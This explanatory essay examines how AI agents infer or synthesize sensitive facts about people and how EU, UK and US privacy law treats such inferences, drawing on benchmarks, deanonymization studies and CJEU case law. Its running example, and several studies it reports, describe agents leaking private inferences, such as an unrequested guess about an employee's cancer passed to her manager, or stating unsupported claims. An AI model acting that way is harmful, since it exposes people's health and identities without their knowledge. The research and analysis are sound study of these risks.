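# Who governs sensitive information that AI agents infer or synthesize

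## What does an AI agent create when it infers or summarizes?

Inferred data is information about a person that somebody deduced or predicted from other data, rather than getting it from the person or observing it directly. Credit scores are a familiar example. AI agents now produce such data as a by-product of everyday work. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model, tools and data sources to pursue a goal in several steps with little human direction. Many agents read mail, calendars, purchases or medical charts and write new statements about people, such as a guess at an illness, a risk rating or a summary of a doctor's visit. Data protection law in Europe and the UK governs these statements to some degree, as does a patchwork of consumer and health-record law in the United States. It is less clear how far those laws protect information that an agent generated rather than collected,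 who is responsible for it, and what the person it describes can do about it.

### How agents come to write about people

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives an example of an agent at work in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The agent finds a trip in an employee's calendar, checks exchange rates, transport and weather, buys the tickets and sends the employee a plan. It splits the goal into a chain of subtasks, directed by a language model, and uses the result of each step in the next. The model on its own retains nothing between sessions, so developers add agent memory, which stores information between steps or sessions, including notes the agent wrote itself. This memory can include a continuously updated profile of the user. Engineers keep separate logs to trace faults, and these may hold the prompts and inferences from every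 task that passed through a given model.

Suppose an employer uses a scheduling agent that a vendor built on another company's language model. The employer is the deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the agent to use. The agent reads the records of an employee, Dana, which show that she has been away on Tuesdays, submitted receipts for taxis to a hospital, and asked for flexible hours. It stores the note "Dana is probably having cancer treatment." It then sends her manager a summary that hints at this, perhaps by recommending cover on Tuesdays "while her health situation continues". Nobody asked for the note or the summary, and Dana had told no one about her health.

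Before writing the note, the agent generated intermediate reasoning text, where the Tuesdays and the hospital first appeared together. If it looked up which clinics the hospital runs on Tuesdays, it sent that query to an outside service. The AEPD calls such tool calls "partial outputs" and warns that they can carry personal data out of the organisation without the user noticing.

Dana's agent might also have recorded a low availability rating that reflected its guess about her health without stating it. *Data protection and privacy risks* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a lettings company whose agent uses wrong information to rate how reliable a would-be tenant is.

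Finally, the agent produces a summary for the manager and, where several agents work together, messages to other agents, such as one that plans training. If any of these outputs is plausible but inaccurate, the error can spread through databases, tools and other agents, which the ICO calls "cascading hallucinations". The ICO presents its report as foresight, not formal guidance, and gives no figures on how often this happens.

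The AEPD suggests beginning any legal analysis of an agent by imagining a human assistant who does the same job with the same records. The comparison is useful partly because it shows where the two differ. A human assistant who filed Dana's receipts might well have had the same suspicion, but would probably have kept quiet about it. An agent produces the suspicion as text from the start, which software tends to save.

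### Provided, observed, derived, inferred

Abrams (2014) sorted personal data into four categories by how it is created, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, used them in *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data* (2019). The categories also differ in how much the person is likely to notice the data being created.

| Category | How it arises | OECD's example | In Dana's case | Awareness |
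|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provided | The person hands it over | A registration | Her request for flexible hours | High |
| Observed | Somebody records what the person does | A loyalty card | Her Tuesday absences | Medium or low |
| Derived | Simple calculation or sorting | Average purchase per visit | The share of Tuesdays she missed | Medium to low |
| Inferred | Statistical or more advanced analysis | Risk of developing a disease | "Probably having cancer treatment" | Low |

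The boundaries between these categories are blurry. The OECD lists credit card purchases as provided data, though few people think of paying as giving someone information, and Dana's taxi receipts could fit in either of the top two rows. The OECD also merges derived and inferred data in its own working scheme. The difference between those two matters for Dana, because anyone with the calendar can check the number of Tuesdays, but recounting them can't establish whether she has cancer.

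Agents also fit the bottom row a little awkwardly. A bank that computes a fraud score has decided what to estimate and which inputs to use, and it can check the results against what customers later did. Nobody at Dana's employer decided to estimate the health of the staff. The agent came up with both the question and the answer, which it wrote as a free-text sentence about one person, using records that the company kept for unrelated reasons.

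### What the records support, and what is true

A summary can restate its sources, as in "Dana has asked for flexible hours". It can also combine them into a statement that none of them contains, such as "On the Tuesdays when Dana is away, she takes a taxi to the hospital." The sources record her Tuesday absences and her taxi rides to the hospital separately, and the combined statement reveals much more than either record does.

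*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of joining. In its leading example, a user gives an agent the date of an appointment in one session and mentions a programme code in another. A public directory entry later shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. The agent can now state that the user is in counselling, where, and when. The researchers wrote 288 synthetic cases on this pattern and had three models confirm that no single session revealed the fact. They then gave the agents ordinary tasks that did not call for it. Across six memory systems, the agent stated the complete fact in at least two of three tries in between 5.9 and 13.9 percent of cases, despite an instruction not to volunteer private information. The histories were artificial and a small model wrote the answers, so these rates are a poor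 guide to commercial products, but the mechanism requires nothing unusual.

In those cases the joined records establish the fact, but Dana's do not. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) breaks a stored memory into the separate claims that must all hold, and counts the memory as supported only if the earlier history backs every one. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of the move, of the job, and of the job causing the move. Dana's note needs evidence that she is the patient, that the visits are for treatment, and that the illness is cancer. Her file has none of this evidence, only a regular trip to a hospital.

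Liu and Zhao audited 400 notes that memory-writing systems had produced from long conversations. Between 17 and 21 percent lacked support even after a search of the wider conversation history. Models meant to screen out unsupported notes let 59 to 89 percent of them through. These figures are estimates because other models did most of the labelling, with a blinded check where they disagreed. In controlled experiments, Liu and Zhao also found that several plausible facts, like the three true ones behind Dana's note, can make an unsupported link between them harder to catch.

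Whether a statement has support is a separate question from whether it is true. If Dana does have cancer, the note is a correct inference from thin evidence, and it harms her because it is correct, since her manager now has a hint of something she had chosen to keep private. In a variant of the case, the note is false because Dana is taking her father to his treatment. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) warns that Google's assistant could make the same kind of mistake. Hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course might lead it to assume that he loves golf, when he goes because he loves his son.

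Woodward's remedy is for the user to correct the assistant. He adds that the assistant aims to avoid proactive assumptions about sensitive matters such as health. Correction works for a personal assistant because the person it describes also reads its replies. But Dana's manager, not Dana, reads the scheduling agent's replies, so Dana has no chance to notice a bad guess, however accurate such guesses are on average.

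The note's false inference is still different from a fabricated statement, such as "Dana told HR that she starts chemotherapy in May" when no such conversation took place. The ICO uses "hallucination" for both invented and misinterpreted facts, which blurs a useful distinction. Someone can trace the inference back to the taxi receipts and see where it went wrong, but the fabricated statement has no source to check. A manager who trusts it will believe that Dana spoke to HR.

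Inferences can also lead people to disclose more facts. If the manager asks Dana about her treatment, she may reply that her father is the one who is ill. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a study that used a language model to play the user, describes the same loop between agents and users, in which the agent's reply reflects something it inferred and the user confirms, corrects or refines it. Dana's correction, which is about her father's health rather than her own, is provided data in Abrams's terms, although the guess that prompted it was not.

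### The legal vocabulary

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's general law on personal data, and the UK keeps an amended version of its own. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) shares the EU's definition of personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". That person is the data subject. A controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and carries most of the legal duties. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. On a first reading, Dana is the data subject, her employer the controller and the vendor a processor, though the legal test for a controller depends on who actually made the decisions. The agent has none of these roles, and the ICO is firm that agents are not legal entities, even if organisations try to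 blame them for errors.

The GDPR also binds organisations outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people within the Union, according to its *General provisions*, as published by Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD).

HIPAA is the US health privacy law. Its Privacy Rule sets national standards for medical records and other identifiable health information, which it calls protected health information, according to the US health department's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*. The rule applies to health plans, clearinghouses, and care providers that carry out certain transactions electronically. Contractors that handle the data for them, known as business associates, also have duties. The department's older guide, *Covered Entities and Business Associates*, says that other organisations do not have to comply. So if Dana worked for a furniture company in Ohio, HIPAA would protect the hospital's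 record of her treatment but not her employer's guess about it.

### Rules that begin with collection

Abrams observed that older privacy regimes presume that organisations gather data mainly from the individual, who has some awareness of it. Much of what privacy law requires in practice follows from that presumption. An organisation tells people what it is gathering, asks for consent where needed, and gathers no more than its purpose requires. Dana's employer could do all of this properly. It has a decent reason to hold each of the three records, and a scheduling agent has a fair reason to read at least two of them, but the sentence about cancer did not exist when any of those checks took place.

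Being careful could not have protected Dana either. Solow-Niederman (2022) argues in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* that machine learning breaks the idea of privacy as control over one's own information, because innocuous data can yield sensitive predictions and nobody can tell in advance which data to guard. Dana would have had to foresee that a taxi receipt could reveal something about her health. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that when an agent stores a harmless fact, the later facts that will make it sensitive have not yet arrived, so a filter at the time of storage finds nothing sensitive to block.

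Restricting access has the same weakness. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zable and Verhulst, 2026) reports an example from Taiwan, where the official traffic-light data is kept on protected government networks. A navigation app still displayed accurate red-light countdowns, which it worked out from GPS traces and the places where vehicles stopped. The company never obtained the official data.

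In the United States, it can also be hard to show that an inference caused harm. *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (Grant, 2026), a short piece in a Minnesota law journal, argues that courts look for a disclosure or some other visible injury, while most inferences never leave the system that made them. By that reasoning, a court might recognise the summary to Dana's manager as an injury, but the stored note may not count as one. Grant allows for an exception in biometric cases, where courts have treated creating a faceprint as significant in itself.

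Privacy law covers more than collection. The GDPR's definition of processing, which the University of Cambridge's *GDPR* guide reproduces, also includes storage, use, and "alignment or combination". An agent that joins Dana's receipts to her calendar is plainly processing personal data. The law's safeguards fit this case less well, because most of them assume that a person was present and handed the data over.

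Dana's father has no dealings with her employer, and the note does not mention him. But a colleague who learns that Dana is well will look for another reason for the hospital trips, and will next guess that a relative is ill. *Privacy by proxy* (2025), from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, points out that the GDPR and its counterparts in California and Colorado rest on individual rights, and that inferences about people who never used a system strain that approach. Dana's father cannot object to a note he has never heard of, which has his daughter's name on it and sits in a system he has never used.

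## How accurately do AI systems infer private facts, and can they hold back?

Researchers were inferring private facts from harmless-looking data well before language models could. Legal scholar Daniel Solove (2026) cites an overview of 327 such studies in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*. In some of the older work he mentions, researchers used only Facebook likes and correctly predicted people's political party 85 percent of the time and their drug use 65 percent of the time. For this kind of study, researchers usually collected a large set of labelled examples and trained a model on them.

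*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether nine off-the-shelf language models could infer eight attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status, from the public comments of 520 Reddit users. In one of the paper's illustrations, a writer complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. GPT-4 was the most accurate model overall, and its first guess was right for 85.5 percent of the labels, ranging from 98 percent for sex down to 63 percent for income. It cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers would.

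A guess counted as right if it matched the researchers' label, which the Reddit users never confirmed. The researchers labeled the profiles by reading them, sometimes with the help of a search engine, and kept only the labels they were at least "quite certain" of. That left 1,066 labels, or about two of the eight attributes per person. The 85.5 percent therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader on questions where the reader had already found enough evidence to answer. It is much less informative about cases like Dana's, where the records are inconclusive.

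### Guessing from very little

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) invented 150 people and gave each model three facts about one of them, typically a job and a hobby or two. The model then had to do tasks such as choosing a birthday present for the person or describing their apartment. A separate model sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about users into restatements, reasonable one-step inferences, stereotypes and inventions. Stereotypes and inventions made up between 35 and 49 percent of the claims from each of the twelve models tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were at the low end, and GPT-5.5 was at 38.5 percent. In a sample of 400 claims, a human who could not see the judging model's labels agreed with it 95 percent of the time on whether a claim had support.

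These rates are a poor estimate of how often an office agent makes things up, because some of the tasks more or less require invention. A model asked to describe an apartment it knows nothing about can only invent one or decline. The share of unsupported claims was 27 percent for the most concrete task and 59 percent for the most imaginative. An unsupported claim could also be true, since the judge checked claims only against the three facts.

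Sun and colleagues also ran a small pilot that is closer to Dana's note. Each model kept a written profile of the user and updated it over eight rounds of conversation. The number of inferred attributes grew steadily for nine of the twelve models, and the five that accumulated them fastest removed only 0.4 to 5 percent of their earlier guesses. The pilot used two invented users, and the researchers instructed the models to preserve what they had already stored, so it mostly shows that a guess can persist when nobody asks the model to reconsider it.

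### Putting a name to a profile

Suppose Dana had written about her father's illness on a forum under a pseudonym. There is better evidence on whether an agent could connect that account to her than on whether it could infer her income or health, because identity is easier to verify.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with web search on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and handles from the profiles and gave the agent what remained. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and offered no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The ground truth is firmer than Staab's labels because the users supplied it themselves. But people who link a CV to a forum account probably aren't trying very hard to hide, and Lermen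 and colleagues say their test profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones.

They also tested the agent on real anonymized data, 33 of the partly redacted interviews Anthropic had published with scientists about their use of AI. The agent proposed a name for eleven. After checking by hand, the researchers judged nine to be correct and found that the transcript contradicted the other two in some respects. The setting is realistic, but the ground truth is weaker because none of the scientists confirmed the match.

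People are much easier to identify when they have written more. In another experiment, the researchers split each Reddit user's film discussions into two profiles and tried to match the halves. With a threshold set so that nine in ten matches were correct, the system found the other half for 3 percent of users whose halves had one film in common and 48 percent of those with ten or more. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) studied people with a large public record. It had agents compile profiles of 30 consenting first authors from a computer science conference, and people checked every extracted fact by hand. The paper describes this set-up as a worst case, since academics have publication lists and professional pages. Dana may have hardly any public information to find.

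Most of the matching experiments make the system look more accurate than it would be in a real investigation, because everyone it looked for was in the pool of candidates. Someone investigating a stranger doesn't know whether there is an account to find, and Lermen and colleagues note that if a match is very unlikely to exist, any name the system offers is probably wrong. The same problem affects guesses about health.

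### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that an employer runs a classifier for some serious illness over its staff records. It catches 90 percent of the people who have the illness, it wrongly flags 5 percent of those who don't, and 2 percent of staff have it. In a company of 10,000 people, 200 are ill and the classifier flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 who are well. That makes 670 flags, of which 180 are correct, or about 27 percent. As a formula:

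P(ill, given a flag) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.27

The same classifier is right about 95 percent of all staff, but a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 98 percent. For half of its flags to be correct, the classifier would have to wrongly flag under 2 percent of healthy staff, down from 5 percent.

Dana takes taxis to a hospital on Tuesdays, and far more than 2 percent of people who do that are ill. But people also go to hospitals every week to visit a relative, volunteer or have physiotherapy, and the agent would need some idea of how common each of these is, which the calendar and receipts don't show.

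If the chance that Dana is having cancer treatment were 27 percent, "probably" would be the wrong word in the note about her. A later summary that shortened "Dana is probably having cancer treatment" to "Dana is having cancer treatment" would be worse, because the manager could no longer tell that this was a guess.

Another agent that reads the note can't tell either, and it can do more damage. Before any flag, the odds that an employee is ill are 2 to 98. A flag is 18 times as likely for an ill person as for a healthy one (90 percent against 5), so it multiplies the odds by 18, which gives the 27 percent. Suppose a second, equally accurate agent finds the note and then looks at the same taxi receipts. If it treats them as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds by 18 again and arrives at 87 percent, although it has learned nothing new. To avoid this, the second agent would need to know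 which records the first one used, as well as the probability it reached.

### Remembered facts in the wrong message

Dana's agent also put its guess into a summary for her manager. Several benchmarks test for this kind of disclosure by giving a model private facts and a message to write. They mostly rely on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that sharing information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting.

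*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, is the closest match to Dana's office. It uses 125 simulated tasks in which an agent searches email, chats and calendars and then writes to a superior, a colleague or an outsider. Each task included four items the recipient needed and four the recipient should not get. In one, a data scientist asks her department head for more computing budget, and the records also show how long she spent on video games while the system was down. Nine models disclosed at least one sensitive item in 16 to 51 percent of tasks, with GPT-5 at 28 percent. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the least but also left out nearly half of what the recipient needed.

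Messages to superiors leaked sensitive information more often than messages from superiors, at rates of 36 and 24 percent for GPT-5. Among three versions of GPT-4.1, the larger ones passed on more of both the necessary and the sensitive information. Instructions to be thorough made GPT-5 leak more often, and its rate nearly doubled when the user also listed where to look. Neither instruction asked for anything private, and a busy manager might easily write either one.

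A language model wrote these cases and sorted the items into necessary and sensitive, and human annotators agreed with its sorting 82.5 to 95 percent of the time. The sensitive items appeared explicitly in the records, so the agent did not have to infer them. Yang and colleagues found lower disclosure rates among agents that had to combine facts from several sessions, but they used smaller models and counted only disclosures of the complete fact.

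In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as an assistant is used for more tasks. They generated ten fictional people with about 147 remembered facts each, and had models write messages on their behalf to landlords, banks, doctors and employers. They ran each task five times and measured the share of facts that a model revealed at least once to someone who should not have received them. This share ranged from 15 percent for GPT-4o to 69 percent for Qwen-3 32B. One message to a landlord about a lease mentioned that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended. Another told a loan officer how much weight the applicant had lost.

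GPT-5's score was 0.1 percent after a single task and 9.6 percent after forty. It reached 25 percent when the researchers ran each prompt five times, because the model leaked different facts on different runs. If messages are independent and a fact has probability p of leaking in any one of them, the chance that it leaks in at least one of n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1 percent chance per message, a fact has about a one in three chance of leaking at least once in forty messages. An agent that sends many messages can therefore be likely to leak a fact even if its error rate per message is low.

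The ground truth in CIMemories is debatable. GPT-5 decided which facts were appropriate for which recipient while playing three characters with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed, which limits the test to fairly clear violations. But GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, so its score partly reflects its agreement with itself. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) also objects that many of the memories make no sense on their own and that a large part of the published labels is missing.

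The benchmark's prompt, modelled on the one OpenAI used, introduces the memories as "inferred from past conversations" and, in the same sentence, as "factual and contextual knowledge about the user". A guess about Dana's health would enter the model's context under that heading, along with her address.

*Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that training a model further to be more helpful could make it worse at telling necessary memories from inappropriate ones, for example by bringing up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. So a base model's good score may not hold for the version that a vendor adapts and sells to Dana's employer.

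When an office runs several agents, each may hold only part of the information needed to infer a private fact. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) constructs 119 such scenarios. In its leading example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another knows who bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and a third holds insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can conclude that a customer named John, who has no diagnosis, is worried about his heart. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, agents running on Qwen3-32B prevented the questioner from reaching the sensitive conclusion in 31 percent of cases, those on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34 percent and those on GPT-5 in 71 percent. The researchers gave the questioner a correct plan, so the leakage in these tests is closer to the maximum than to a typical rate.

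### What the safeguards cost

The simplest safeguard is to remove identifying details from the text beforehand. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymiser, which deleted every place name it detected but left local slang and passing references. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86 to 55 percent. Accuracy dropped by 41 percentage points for facts the writer had stated outright, but by only 8 for those that human readers had found hardest to infer. Models rarely declined to guess in 2023. Google's had the highest refusal rate, at 11 percent, and many of those refusals seemed to be reactions to upsetting topics in the comments.

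Telling the model to be careful helps somewhat. In Fu and colleagues' office tasks, an instruction to withhold sensitive information cut GPT-5's leak rate from 28 to 21 percent, but the share of necessary items that reached the recipient also fell, from 93 to 81 percent. A more elaborate prompt, which had the model consider who was writing to whom before choosing what to include, resulted in a leak rate of 22 percent and preserved a little more of the useful content. Mireshghallah and colleagues found the same tradeoff with stricter wording, where GPT-5 revealed fewer inappropriate facts mainly because it revealed fewer facts overall.

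Yang and colleagues compared instructions with four other measures on two memory systems, A-Mem and MemGPT. The table shows how often the agent disclosed the complete private fact and how often it completed the task, as percentages of cases.

| Measure | A-Mem: disclosed | A-Mem: completed | MemGPT: disclosed | MemGPT: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 20.1 | 11.1 | 18.1 |
| Privacy instruction | 13.2 | 20.2 | 5.9 | 20.9 |
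| Masking personal details in the records | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Removing names and codes that link records | 5.6 | 19.2 | 1.4 | 20.6 |
| Retrieving one record instead of up to five | 0.0 | 13.2 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| Second model filters the answer | 0.0 | 27.8 | 0.3 | 28.1 |

Completion rates were low in every condition, even with no safeguard. Masking stopped the disclosures but reduced the number of completed tasks by about two thirds or more. Removing the links between records appears from the table to have had little effect on task completion, but refusals roughly doubled, and answers became less helpful on tasks that depended on the records' content.

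The filter appears to have performed best, which is encouraging, with two qualifications. First, completion rose mostly because some tasks counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal details, which a filter removes. Completion did not rise similarly on tasks about content. Second, the filter was given information about what each task permitted. Somebody has to write that down for every kind of task, and at Dana's employer nobody had considered that a scheduling summary might touch on health.

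Patil and colleagues' results for groups of agents are more encouraging. When each agent tried to work out what the questioner might be after, the agents blocked 89 to 97 percent of the sensitive inferences but did worse on legitimate questions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, success on those fell from 66 to 53 percent. When the agents voted on each question and a single objection could block it, they stopped 87 to 90 percent of the sensitive inferences and succeeded on slightly more legitimate questions than with no defence. To vote sensibly, though, the agents had to share the history of what the questioner had asked and what each of them had answered, which puts in one place some of the information that the company had kept apart.

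A model can also check its own claims before saving them. Sun and colleagues found these checks moderately useful for ranking a single model's claims, so a developer could use them to hold back the least reliable ones. But they are a bad way to choose between models. Qwen3-8B rated 13 percent of its own claims as unsupported, while the outside judge rated 49 percent as unsupported. Across the twelve models, those that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them, although with so few models the correlation is uncertain and could be close to zero.

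How well a safeguard protects Dana depends largely on when it acts. A filter on outgoing messages could have stopped the summary to her manager, but it would have left the note in the agent's memory, where a later task could retrieve it. Masking the hospital's name before the agent stored the receipts might have prevented both the summary and the note, but the agent could then no longer book her next taxi there. Deleting the note afterwards does not undo the summary because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the recipient has already learned what it contained.

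## Is an inference about a person personal data?

The GDPR's rights and duties apply only to personal data. The agent's note about Dana almost certainly qualifies. If it didn't, she could not demand to see it and her employer would not have to justify keeping it. Some other things that an agent writes are harder to classify, partly because the EU's highest court has ruled that one kind of assessment is personal data and another is not.

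### Taking the definition apart

The GDPR's definition of personal data begins with "any information". In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read those words to include opinions and assessments as well as facts, and information that is neither private nor sensitive. The case concerned a failed accountancy exam. The court decided it under the 1995 directive that the GDPR later replaced, but both definitions begin with the same words. Dana's employer therefore can't take the note outside the definition by calling it a guess.

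The information must also be "relating to" a person. According to the court, information meets this test if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. The note's content links it to Dana because it is about her health. Purpose and effect matter more for the agent's less obvious outputs. Suppose the agent looks up the hospital's clinic timetable and saves a copy in Dana's file to explain her absences. The timetable isn't about Dana, but the agent's purpose in saving it links it to her. A new rota that gives her Tuesday clients to a colleague is linked to her by its effect on her work and perhaps her pay, even if it doesn't mention her.

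Finally, the person must be "identified or identifiable". The note contains Dana's name, but a staff number would also meet this requirement. In the accountancy case, the exam script carried an identification number. The court thought it irrelevant whether the examiner knew whose script it was, because the institute that set the exam could easily identify the candidate from the number.

A statement can be personal data about more than one person. The court held that an examiner's comments relate to both the candidate and the examiner. Dana's note has no human author, so nobody is in the examiner's position. But if the agent had written "Dana takes her father to his cancer treatment", that sentence would be personal data about both Dana and her father, even though it doesn't name him.

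### The legal analysis in an immigration file

The CJEU's *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), usually known as *YS and Others*, reached the opposite result. Three foreign nationals had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands. In such cases, an immigration officer who was not authorised to sign the decision drafted it and attached a "minute" explaining the draft to a more senior colleague. The minute listed the applicant's name, date of birth, nationality, ethnicity and religion, described what the applicant had told the immigration service, set out the relevant law, and assessed the facts under that law. This last part, the "legal analysis", ran from a few sentences to several pages, and in the longer ones the officer considered whether the applicant's story was credible.

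Until July 2009 the service gave the minute to any applicant who asked. The minister then replaced it with a summary of the personal data it contained, because the requests took too much work, applicants often misread the analysis, and officers had started to record less of their internal discussion. YS had been refused a permit, and the other two applicants had received permits without being told the reasons. All three wanted to read the minute itself.

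The court held that the facts about the applicants were personal data but the legal analysis was not. At most, the analysis was information about how the authority had assessed an applicant's situation and applied the law to it. The court rejected the European Commission's argument that an analysis of one named person's circumstances must relate to that person.

They supported their reading by pointing to the purpose of the right of access, which is to let people check that data about them is correct and have errors fixed. An applicant cannot check and correct a legal analysis this way, so access to it would amount to a right to see government documents, which the directive did not provide. Personal data quoted in the analysis was still personal data, however, and the applicants were entitled to a full and intelligible summary of that data.

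### The examiner's comments

Peter Nowak was a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed an open-book exam in finance and management accounting four times. He challenged the last result in 2009 without success, and in 2010 he asked the accountancy institute for all the personal data it held on him. It sent him 17 documents but withheld the exam script, which it said contained no personal data. The Irish Data Protection Commissioner agreed and used a provision on frivolous or vexatious complaints to decline to investigate his. Nowak lost in three Irish courts before the Supreme Court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

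The CJEU ruled for Nowak and found all three links between him and his answers. Their content reflected his knowledge and way of thinking and, if handwritten, his handwriting. The institute collected them to judge his abilities, and their use could affect whether he entered the profession. The examiner's comments were also his personal data because they recorded an opinion of his performance and could have the same effects. The Commissioner and the Irish government objected that candidates would then have rights to see and correct their scripts. The court replied that whether information is personal data cannot depend on the consequences of classifying it that way. The exam questions, however, were not Nowak's personal data.

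The court also held that the accuracy of an assessment depends on the purpose of collecting the data. An exam is meant to measure how much a candidate knows at the time, and wrong answers are evidence of that, so a candidate can't use data protection law to correct them afterwards. A script would be inaccurate if the institute had mixed it up with someone else's or lost some of its pages. A comment would be inaccurate if it failed to record what the examiner thought, so on this view a harsh or even unfair comment is accurate data as long as the examiner meant it.

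### Can both judgments stand?

If the judges had applied the 2017 test to the Dutch minute, they would probably have reached a different result. An officer's view on whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth is about that person, the officer wrote it to help decide on the application, and the decision has serious consequences for the applicant. Yet the court did not overrule *YS and Others* and instead cited it as a contrast. Three of the five judges sat in both cases, including the one responsible for drafting both judgments, so an oversight is unlikely.

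One way to reconcile the cases is by subject matter. The Dutch analysis was about what the law required on given facts, whereas the examiner's comments were about how well someone had done. This distinction works when an officer merely notes which policy applies, but it works badly for a view about credibility, which is a judgment of the person. Another way, which the court itself used to distinguish the cases, is to ask whether access would help the person check anything. But the errors the court had in mind in 2017 were clerical, such as mixed-up scripts, and an immigration officer can make a similar error by putting one applicant's statement in another's file.

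Scholars disagree about how much of the older case still applies. Wachter, in *Data protection in the age of Big Data*, calls the case law inconsistent because the court clearly excluded inferences in 2014 and included them in 2017. She adds that neither judgment gave people a right over how others assess them. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, build on that criticism to propose a new right. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, rely on the exam case to conclude that an inference is personal data whenever it is about an identifiable person, even if that person supplied none of the material behind it. This is probably the better prediction of what a court would do today, since the CJEU relied on the exam case again in 2025.

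Dana's note should count as personal data under either judgment. "Dana is probably having cancer treatment" is a claim about a fact in her life, and she is better placed than anyone to check it, whereas the applicants could not check the legal analysis in this way. Her employer might compare the agent's reasoning to the Dutch officer's, and for some outputs the comparison is fair. For example, "Company policy requires cover after three absences on the same weekday, and that applies here" closely resembles a legal analysis, although the absences it refers to are still personal data.

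### False guesses, probabilities and groups

False information about a person can still be personal data. The GDPR requires organisations to correct or erase inaccurate personal data, which would make no sense if false statements were not personal data. So if Dana is well and her father is the patient, the note is still personal data about Dana. The same goes for statements that a model makes up. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a complaint that the campaign group noyb filed with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, after a language model attributed an invented criminal history to a named man. A task force of European regulators had already concluded in May 2024 that the duty of accuracy applies to such outputs, however hard they are to prevent.

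It is harder to say whether a false inference is legally inaccurate, because that depends on the purpose of the record. If Dana's note is meant to record what the agent concluded, it is accurate even if she is healthy, just as an examiner's mistaken comment is an accurate record of the examiner's opinion. If the note is meant to tell her manager about her health and she is healthy, it is inaccurate. Everyone involved in an accountancy exam knows its purpose beforehand, but nobody chose a purpose for the note, so the employer could pick the more convenient one later. The GDPR requires the employer to settle on a purpose in advance, so it would then have to explain why it had not.

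Expressing the guess as a probability does not change whether it is personal data. "Dana has a 27 percent chance of being ill" is an assessment of Dana, but it is hard to see how she could prove it inaccurate. If 27 percent of the people who receive that score turn out to be ill, the score is well calibrated, even if Dana is healthy. She could show that an input was wrong, for example that some of the taxi receipts belonged to a colleague, but she would need the results for many other people to show that the score itself was unreliable. Darapaneni and colleagues note that neither EU nor Indian law explains how to establish that an inference is inaccurate.

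An agent may also reason from a statement about a group, such as "people who go to hospital every week are often seriously ill", which isn't personal data about Dana or anyone else. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) discusses a study that links smoking to cancer. Anyone can use the finding to infer something about a smoker, whether or not that smoker took part. A 2014 opinion by EU regulators doesn't separate this kind of inference from one that depends on a particular person's data. The paper warns that the regulators' approach, taken to the extreme, could turn "people who are over 50 are also over 40" into personal data. For judging whether a dataset is anonymous, the paper proposes counting only what someone could learn about a person because that person's data was used.

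This changes once the agent applies the generalisation to Dana. "Dana goes to hospital every week, so she may be seriously ill" relates to her by its content, even though the evidence that she may be ill comes from other people. The agent can also apply the generalisation without writing anything about health. If it lowers the availability rating of everyone who makes regular hospital trips, Dana's rating relates to her and reflects the inference. A statement about a very small group can also identify someone. "One of the three people in accounts is having cancer treatment" is effectively about Dana if her two colleagues are at their desks every Tuesday.

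### Reasoning that nobody saved

The agent's intermediate reasoning text was personal data for as long as it existed, even if it disappeared a few seconds after it led to the note. The definition of personal data does not require data to be stored, and the GDPR covers combining and using data as well as keeping it. A human assistant's unspoken suspicion is different because no machine ever processed it.

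This status may do Dana little good once there is nothing left for her to see. Access rights can also affect what people write down, as the Dutch minister believed had happened in the immigration service. A developer who expects employees to ask for an agent's reasoning might stop keeping it. That would leave fewer copies of a sensitive guess but make it harder to find out how the agent arrived at it.

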